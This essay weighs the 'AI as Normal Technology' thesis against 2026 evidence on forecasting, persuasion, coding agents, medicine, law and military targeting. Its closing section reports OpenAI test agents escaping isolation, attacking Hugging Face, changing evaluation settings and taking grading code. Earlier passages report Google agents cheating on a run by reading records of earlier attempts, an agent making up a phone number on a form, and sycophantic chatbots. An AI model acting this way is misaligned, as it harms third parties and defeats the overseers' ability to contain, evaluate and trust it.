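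Metaculus tests this in tournaments between bots and its Pro forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, it gave 348 questions to bots from 54 developers, and ten Pros answered 96 of them. The Pros won easily. The bot team scored −20.03 on a scale where zero means the teams are equal.

Between January and April 2026, Metaculus repeated the comparison with 99 questions and the ten best bots. It combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team scored −1.25 (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Many of the questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, were not about geopolitics.

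ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. It uses Brier scores, which square the difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and estimated that AI would catch up in November.

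AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which no AI system had done before. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas ForecastBench's other questions are about data series such as share prices, where AI has an advantage because it can look up a lot of data.

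The superforecasters had not competed since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute used statistics to compare their old forecasts with new AI forecasts on different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares constantly improving systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters and has a reputation to defend, but the institute itself accepts that its method becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

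Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters received the current market price with each question, so they could score well by copying it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse on these questions than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few out of hundreds will always look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A market price combines the judgement of many traders, so it resembles the team that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and AI had not clearly outperformed it.

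In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems would match top professional forecasters in about six months, though some people in the field expected it sooner. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the same blog, he gave a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass human forecasters and a 30 percent chance that it will level off near them.

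Alexander's post answers Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be near the limit of how well events can be forecast. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for instance with salary caps. On Metaculus questions, expert forecasters beat a constant answer of 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, about three times as much as the markets did for sports. His reply shows that world events are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show how much AI could improve on human forecasts.

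To estimate that, Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He assumes that AI will improve on people about as much as earlier advances improved on what came before, and gets possible upper limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50 percent chance to an event that then happened, he estimates that AI forecasters at these three levels would, on average, have given it a 54, 56 or 62 percent chance. He admits that his calculations are rough, but they show that the answer depends on what "meaningfully" means, since a trader could make a fortune from a four-point advantage that most voters would never notice.

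The prediction is a real test only if "simple automated tools" excludes the best AI. If a team can use the AI forecaster it is competing against, it can copy the forecaster's answer whenever it has nothing to add, and the prediction can hardly fail. Good bots are also easy to obtain, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten in the spring tournament, according to Metaculus. Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute set out to compare AI with experts who have such tools.

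The prediction has held so far, because nobody has shown that AI is meaningfully better at forecasting than a trained team. But it looks much less safe than it did in April 2025, because the bots' deficit on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to about 1 in less than a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI can reach the human level but will level off there, so the results after parity will matter more than the progress towards it.

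### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they stress self-interest because experiments often ask for much less. One example they give is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a Google DeepMind study. In some of its tests, people talked to an AI system and then said whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In others, the system tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure. The researchers acknowledged that the tests were not very realistic.

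Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People earned money for right answers on a quiz. As they answered, they chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders received bonuses for succeeding. Claude still got more people to choose the answer it argued for, whether that answer was right or wrong, and the people it misled earned less.

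This is evidence against the prediction, since AI was better than people at persuading quiz-takers to give wrong answers that lost them money. But the losses were small, and the quiz-takers were misled about a fact, which is easier than getting people to do something they know is bad for them. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people, and an experienced salesman or fraudster would have been harder to beat. The result therefore doesn't refute the prediction as worded, though the experiment used a model from 2024, and much more capable ones have come out since.

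Researchers may never be able to properly test whether AI systems are better than people at persuading others to act against their own interest. No ethics committee would approve an experiment in which an AI system and a professional con artist tried to take people's money. Most of the evidence will probably come from real crimes and accidents, where it is hard to know what a human persuader would have achieved. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that AI had not been used to manipulate elections in the way many people had predicted, and that most observers had not foreseen the harm chatbots do by flattering and agreeing with their users, including what the press calls AI psychosis. This behavior can lead users to act against their own interest even when the chatbot is not being used to persuade them of anything.

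The prediction also leaves out scale. A con artist can manipulate only a few people at once, but an AI system can talk to millions. Even if it never became more persuasive than a skilled person, it could do far more damage.

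## Coding agents and the work of software engineers

Software engineering is the hardest case for the slow-diffusion argument to explain. Programmers have adopted coding agents quickly, few laws restrict which tools they use, and automated tests can check much of their code. In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the profession a good leading indicator. A month earlier, he and Kapoor had argued that AI had caused no mass layoffs even among software engineers, and that most other professions were likely to be better protected.

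"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most of the delay comes from adaptation, so rapid uptake of coding agents alone does not contradict it. A better test is whether agents have changed how much software people finish and how many engineers companies need.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into three layers. Deciding means finding out what customers need, writing a specification and planning. Executing means designing the program, coding and debugging. Delivering means testing the software, fitting it into a customer's systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Engineers switch between the layers throughout a project.

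In this account, agents shrink only the middle layer, execution. Narayanan estimated in his keynote that execution was "only maybe one-third of the work to begin with", and said that the other two layers were arguably growing as it shrank. The estimate is rough, since the June essay cites a 2019 paper which found that coding took anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time, depending on the study.

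Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for each of the other layers. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it too, so companies have to compete on decisions that AI cannot yet make. They see no end to this process because software keeps getting more complex. Delivery resists automation because someone has to be accountable. They think today's AI is so unreliable that a company would risk its existence by releasing important code that nobody understood. Even if AI became reliable, society could choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms.

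The first reason explains why human decisions would stay valuable, but a company might need far fewer people to make them. The second depends partly on political choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that software has very few regulatory barriers. Liability may force a bank to employ engineers who understand its payment system, but it gives the maker of a phone game much less reason to do so.

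The idea that coding is the easier part of the job is much older than coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *No Silver Bullet*, an essay the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote 40 years ago. Brooks distinguished between software's accidental complexity, which comes from things like clumsy programming languages, and its essential complexity, which comes from the difficulty of specifying what a program should do. Better tools reduce only the accidental kind, so he expected no tool, including AI, to make programmers ten times as productive.

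Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator. The machine does the lifting, and the person's job is to operate, understand and control it. The comparison describes well how many programmers now work, but it is less reassuring about jobs, since one person with a crane can replace many people who carried loads by hand. Whether the other engineers find work depends on how much more software people want built.

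Critics also doubt that agents will stay in the middle layer. In May 2026, a technology executive argued that companies would always need human engineers because AI was finding security flaws much faster than anyone was fixing them. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #170* that AI would get good at things it is not yet good at, such as fixing the flaws.

### How far faster coding can speed up the whole job

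Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. It works equally well for a job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new feature takes 30 hours, ten for each layer. If agents make execution ten times as fast, execution takes one hour and the whole feature takes 21. The engineer then works 30/21, or about 1.43, times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.5.

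The result changes a great deal if agents also help with specification, testing and maintenance.

| What agents do | Hours needed, out of 30 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Make execution ten times as fast | 21 | 1.43 |
| Make execution instant | 20 | 1.5 |
| Make execution ten times and delivery twice as fast | 16 | 1.88 |
| Make execution and delivery ten times as fast | 12 | 2.5 |
| Make all three layers ten times as fast | 3 | 10 |
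| Make execution ten times as fast, while the other layers each grow by a fifth | 25 | 1.2 |

Most of the productivity gain comes from speeding up the last layer. Speeding up the first layer tenfold saves nine hours and makes the engineer 1.43 times as fast. Speeding up the last layer tenfold also saves nine hours, but it quadruples the engineer's speed, from 2.5 to 10 times the original. Productivity could therefore rise slowly for years and then very quickly as agents take over the last human tasks. Small gains so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but also with much faster change later.

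The possible speed-up also depends on how much of an engineer's time coding takes to begin with. If coding takes 9 percent, making it instant speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.1. If it takes 61 percent, the factor is almost 2.6.

Anthropic, which expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, cites the same law. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company now has Claude read every proposed change before it goes into the shared code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 repairs that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

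Reviewing and repairing software are part of delivery, the layer that Narayanan said agents were not speeding up. Anthropic is describing its own product, and this kind of repair suits AI because a computer can count the errors. But the examples are still hard to reconcile with the claim that agents speed up only execution.

Amdahl's law assumes that engineers keep doing the same mix of work. Once code takes little effort to produce, they may take on jobs that need more of it, such as repairs that nobody would otherwise have made. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If it is zero, extra code cannot make up for missing review, and Amdahl's limit holds. If it is one, a standard formula calculates output by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to the power of its share. With a share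 of one third for coding, eight times as much code would double output, because the cube root of eight is two.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

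### From code to finished software

The best estimate of the elasticity is much closer to zero than to one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their output.

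Developers who had adopted all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes) but only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions of a program). Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 and attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as review.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study as evidence for their model, but they pair figures from two different results. They write that agents increased code eightfold and releases by 30 percent. The eightfold increase is for interactive agents such as Claude Code, which increased releases by 20 percent. The 30 percent increase is for all the tools together, which increased code seventeenfold. Both correct pairs show a larger gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases, so the mistake makes their evidence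 look weaker than it is.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They could measure quality only indirectly, and they had little information about software that companies build for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the growth. Releases also range from one small fix to a year's work, and developers may have put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues also say future gains depend partly on whether models learn to write code that needs less review. The review bottleneck could shrink with the next few models.

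Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total consumer use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

AI companies and their customers often report how much of their code AI writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, collects several such figures. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20 to 30 percent for some projects. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

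These shares have risen very fast, but more slowly than the industry's boldest forecast. According to Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could be writing 90 percent of all code before the end of that year. Google was still below that level in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the share of AI-written code almost irrelevant to jobs. The GitHub results support this view, because writing far more code produced only slightly more finished software.

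There are also signs that delivery is growing, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The same review cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. In another dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers kept only 44 percent of agent-written code in the version they finally saved. Code that agents wrote without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers in this dataset had volunteered to record their work, so they may not be typical.

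### Why the controlled trials became harder to run

Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, so the project may explain some of their higher output. Comparing them with similar developers who didn't adopt the tool corrects for this only partly. Randomised trials avoid the problem, and the largest early one involved 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among juniors, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

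In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers still believed that AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

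METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new participants, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

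METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those asked said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most.

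METR's trouble is good evidence of how much programmers had come to rely on agents. Within about a year of the first coding agents, many skilled programmers were unwilling to do half of their work without them, even when paid $50 an hour. Their unwillingness is weaker evidence that agents made them more productive, because the developers in METR's first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

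Other methods give larger estimates but have other weaknesses. In January 2026, a researcher at METR (2026) examined how seven colleagues used Claude Code and estimated that it had made the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher considered this a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and thought the true figure was substantially lower. Time savings can overstate productivity gains partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have spent time on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken a long time to build without it but is worth much less than that time. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it therefore asked how much more value they created with AI instead of how much faster they worked.

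By November, METR had stopped asking participants to work without any AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

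METR's pilot used one task that a computer could score, so it mainly measured execution. In the June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI had already largely compressed the middle layer, and that making it instant and perfect would change little. But people in the pilot who had a strong model still spent hours on execution, and a better model saved almost half of that time, so the middle layer may have had more left to compress than they thought.

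### Two projects that agents carried out almost alone

Narayanan and Kapoor have also tested what agents can do without an engineer. In the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the steps around the programming than in the programming itself. These steps, such as obtaining certificates, hosting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers, belong to the delivery layer and tend to be slow and bureaucratic.

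The agent finished a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. People had to intervene five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was avoidable, because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store image had formatting errors.

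Building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent then spent about $975 checking whether Apple had approved it, even though it cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. Apple's review took ten days. An infinitely fast agent would have saved 45 minutes of that time, which illustrates how an outside institution can limit the benefit of speed.

Yet the agent also did nearly all of the delivery work that did not legally or technically require a person. This shows that parts of delivery can be automated, and the researchers took it seriously enough to warn Apple about a possible flood of automated submissions four weeks before they published. But a single attempt at an easy app cannot show how often agents would succeed or whether they could maintain something complicated.

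Google (2026) said in May that 93 agents running its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The system could run the game Doom. Google acknowledged that the code was below the standard of veteran developers and that the system lacked many features of modern operating systems, such as sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another for security. It also reported that the agents had cheated on an earlier run by reading records of previous attempts.

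In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that outsiders could not check Google's claim. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, or said how many attempts had failed or exactly what it counted as human help. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, with many examples online, and Google reported no test of whether the agents had copied one.

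Their objection to the single-prompt claim is weaker. They called the claim misleading because Google mentioned prompts of "many thousands of lines", but in Google's account those lines are the instructions that organise the team of agents. Google released these instructions to some customers as a product and said it had also used them for other projects, including a photo editor, so a user could perhaps give such a team a short request. Google still did not report what it cost to develop the instructions, so $916 is the price of one successful run, and the whole experiment must have cost more.

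Rabanser and colleagues credited Google for reporting the cost. They also concluded that the project added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. This is a real concession about agents' ability to carry out work, but the project provides little evidence that they can decide what to build, because people have known for decades what a basic operating system should do.

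### Layoffs and hiring

If agents speed up only part of the job, companies should have little reason to lay off many engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor checked this by investigating the reasons for several layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI.

- In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, and its founder said AI made smaller teams possible. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.
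- In April, Snap cut about 1,000 jobs, and its chief executive said AI generated 65 percent of new code. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts fell on one division, which worked on augmented reality.
- In May, Intuit cut 3,000 jobs as it announced deals with AI companies. Its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

They call it AI washing when companies blame AI for layoffs because it sounds better than blaming poor finances. In one survey, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI for this reason. In another, of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts because they expected AI to replace workers, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they were using. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to say whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said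 yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

Meta's layoffs are harder to explain this way. According to Gergely, in *The Pulse*, the company laid off about 10 percent of its engineers in May 2026 while reporting record revenue and profits, and it had wanted to shrink teams by 60 percent because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies selling AI may cut other departments to pay for it, and Meta is investing heavily in AI. But wanting much smaller teams implies that managers think the same work needs fewer people, though they may be wrong.

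Layoffs are also a poor measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because companies that need fewer engineers can hire fewer and wait for others to leave. Better evidence comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, who found that employment of American coders was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, there would be about 9 percent fewer jobs than without AI. The study did not count self-employed programmers, some of whom may have used AI to start businesses.

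A 9 percent loss overall could mean a much larger loss among junior engineers, because slower hiring mainly affects people who do not yet have a job. If juniors made up a fifth of the profession and suffered the whole loss, almost half of their jobs would be missing. The average does not show whether something like this has happened, and the June essay leaves the differences between junior and senior engineers to a later essay.

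Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and to live in the Global North. The earlier trial of 4,867 developers found that junior developers benefited more, perhaps because the tools have changed. Autocomplete helps people who write code slowly, whereas agents help those who can judge the code's quality. Companies may then prefer one senior engineer with several agents to a team of beginners. That would also cause a problem for the future Narayanan and Kapoor predict, in which more people work at controlling AI, because beginners would have fewer jobs in which to learn how.

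Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for engineers may well grow. Since the 1950s, when there were almost no programmers, people have bought more software as it has become cheaper. Mechanisation destroyed most farm jobs because people can eat only so much. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that lawyers or doctors will write their own software with AI instead of hiring engineers, since people made similar predictions about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL.

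Amdahl's law determines how much demand for software must grow to keep all engineers employed. If engineers become 1.43 times as productive, demand must grow by 43 percent, which seems easy given how much software has spread in the past. If agents take over most of the work in all three layers and engineers become ten times as productive, demand must grow tenfold. Past tools also made programmers far more productive without causing unemployment, but people still had to write the code.

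### Whether software fits the thesis

So far, software output and employment fit the thesis well. Developers wrote many times more code but released only slightly more software, and the number of coders kept growing. Bottlenecks outside execution explain both results better than the theory that AI replaces engineers as soon as it can program.

Early adoption of coding agents fits the argument for slow diffusion less well, because programmers built agents into their daily work in a year or two. That speed makes it hard to treat slow human habits as a general law. Habits seem to change quickly when a tool is cheap, its mistakes are easy to catch and undo, and workers can choose it for themselves. Few professions meet all of these conditions, so programmers' quick adoption does not show that nurses or judges will change as fast. Accountants, analysts and others who work entirely on computers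 may come much closer to meeting them.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account is the claim that better AI will not compress the work of deciding and delivering. Their evidence shows that these layers held back output up to early 2026, but not that they will keep doing so, and agents have already begun to review code, repair old systems and submit apps. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that people could choose to keep control, but competing software companies have strong reasons to give it up wherever mistakes do little harm.

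Fast coding could also speed up diffusion in other professions. Much of the delay there comes from turning a model into a product that fits a particular clinic, court or factory, and this is largely software work. If agents make such products much cheaper to build, product development, the second of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, would get shorter for everyone, although people in each workplace would still have to decide whether to trust the products.

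## High-stakes uses and the adaptation of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where its mistakes do the most harm. Hospitals, courts and airlines face laws, liability and professional standards, so they try new tools on minor work first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they wrote that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They knew of no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. If they are right, society has years to learn how a system fails and to write rules for it.

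"AI as Normal Technology" does not treat companies as cautious by nature. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all neglected safety until regulation made them pay for it. The essay contrasts self-driving cars with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, everybody knows which company's car it was. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do, so the companies had less reason to make them safe, and regulators were slow to act.

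The contrast suggests that caution slows the adoption of AI only when people can trace a mistake to the system and whoever chose to use it suffers the consequences. Medicine meets these conditions better than law does, and war hardly meets them.

### Medicine

Doctors answer for their diagnoses under malpractice law and professional codes, and regulators review many medical devices. In American Medical Association surveys, 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the surveys to show that AI use in medicine is less risky than it sounds. Most doctors used AI for something, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought second opinions were a sensible use, because even an unreliable system can catch an error.

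Those surveys ended before reasoning models were common, and hospitals have since bought a great deal of AI. *The deployment has already happened*, a 2026 newsletter article, cites industry data that two-thirds of hospitals using Epic, a major medical records system, had "ambient" AI tools. These tools typically listen to a consultation and draft the notes. CommonSpirit Health was running about 250 AI tools in its 150 or so hospitals, and Banner Health had given 55,000 employees a chatbot based on Claude.

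These figures come from a weak source, but even if they are accurate, they fit what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because a doctor can read a drafted note and easily correct it before signing. The figures don't show how often AI changes a diagnosis or treatment, which would be a better test. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) still described the spread of AI as slow in intensive care, where decisions are most urgent.

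Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite an older, more troubling example, a tool that Epic sells to detect sepsis early. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it before hospitals used it, and no formal system monitored how well it worked across hospitals. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* then found that it was poor at identifying sepsis.

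Those 170 providers were a small share of American health care, so adoption was not especially fast, but they still adopted the software before there was enough evidence that it worked. When a patient dies of undetected sepsis, it is hard to tell whether the software, the staff or bad luck was responsible. Slow adoption gives people time to test a tool but does not guarantee that anyone will test it.

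### Law

Narayanan and Kapoor examined the legal profession with Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They distinguish outputs, such as contracts and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. They argue that AI will make outputs cheaper, but that professional regulation, competition between opposing lawyers, and the time human judges need will by default keep outcomes from getting cheaper.

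Most American states allow only lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's case. Curl and colleagues describe the effect on people sued over debts. These lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of defendants lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but one box refers to "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a court to protect them from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. A chatbot could easily give the same help, but its provider would face the same legal risk.

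Competition can use up the savings from AI even where its use is legal. Suppose each side in a lawsuit files 20 motions at $5,000 apiece, and AI cuts the price to $1,000. Each side could save $80,000. But if one side files more motions to gain an advantage, the other has to respond. If both end up filing 100, each still spends $100,000, neither has gained anything, and the judge has 200 motions to read instead of 40.

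Curl and colleagues think something similar happened when documents became digital. Computers made documents easier to search, but each side could also demand far more of them from the other. Large companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase. They also say their argument doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning, which AI could make cheaper.

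Judges are the last bottleneck. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Judges could respond by taking longer over cases, delegating more of them, or making it harder to sue. Curl and colleagues want people to keep deciding cases, and acknowledge that this is a value judgement.

Their paper is good evidence that better AI need not bring cheaper justice soon. It gives less support to the idea that legal barriers hold back the most harmful uses, since the law slowed a safer use more than a dangerous one. Technology helped debt collectors buy up old debts and sue cheaply, and some overwhelmed courts began to handle the cases without judges and with lax standards of evidence. Meanwhile, the rules on legal practice hindered volunteers who wanted to help people fill in a form.

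### Targeting in the Iran war

Narayanan and Kapoor left out military AI because much of it is classified and because it needed separate analysis. They also argued that countries have little reason to race into careless civilian use, since most of the resulting accidents would happen at home. In war, however, the victims of a targeting mistake usually live in the enemy's country, so they cannot vote against the government responsible and have little chance of suing it.

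The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

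Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

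It is therefore unclear whether AI contributed to the deaths, since people working from outdated intelligence could have made the same mistake without it. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half, which leaves less time to notice that a building is a school, even with many teams working in parallel. Whatever the Pentagon concludes, the war is a clear example of heavy reliance on AI in a task where mistakes kill people. The essay left out military AI, which kept its argument consistent but excluded the case in which caution was least likely to work.

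Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), although a court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the designation a worrying example of government control over AI. It also shows that a government can penalise a company for trying to limit dangerous uses.

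### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also gained access to OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

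The incident is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim that AI does harm at deployment, not during development. These agents were not part of a product, and no customer had trusted them with anything. They harmed another company while OpenAI was running the kind of test that is supposed to come before deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting agents reach outside computers amounts to deployment, whatever the company calls it. They could add that better isolation and monitoring, which are among the external controls they recommend, would have prevented the attack. The second point is convincing. The first preserves their claim but weakens it, because if deployment includes a laboratory's own tests, it can happen long before the public, regulators or other companies know that a system exists, leaving society no time to adapt.

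OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In September, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI faced legal consequences within four months, far sooner than social media companies did. The law did not prevent this attack, but the lawsuit may make other laboratories more careful.

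### Resilience

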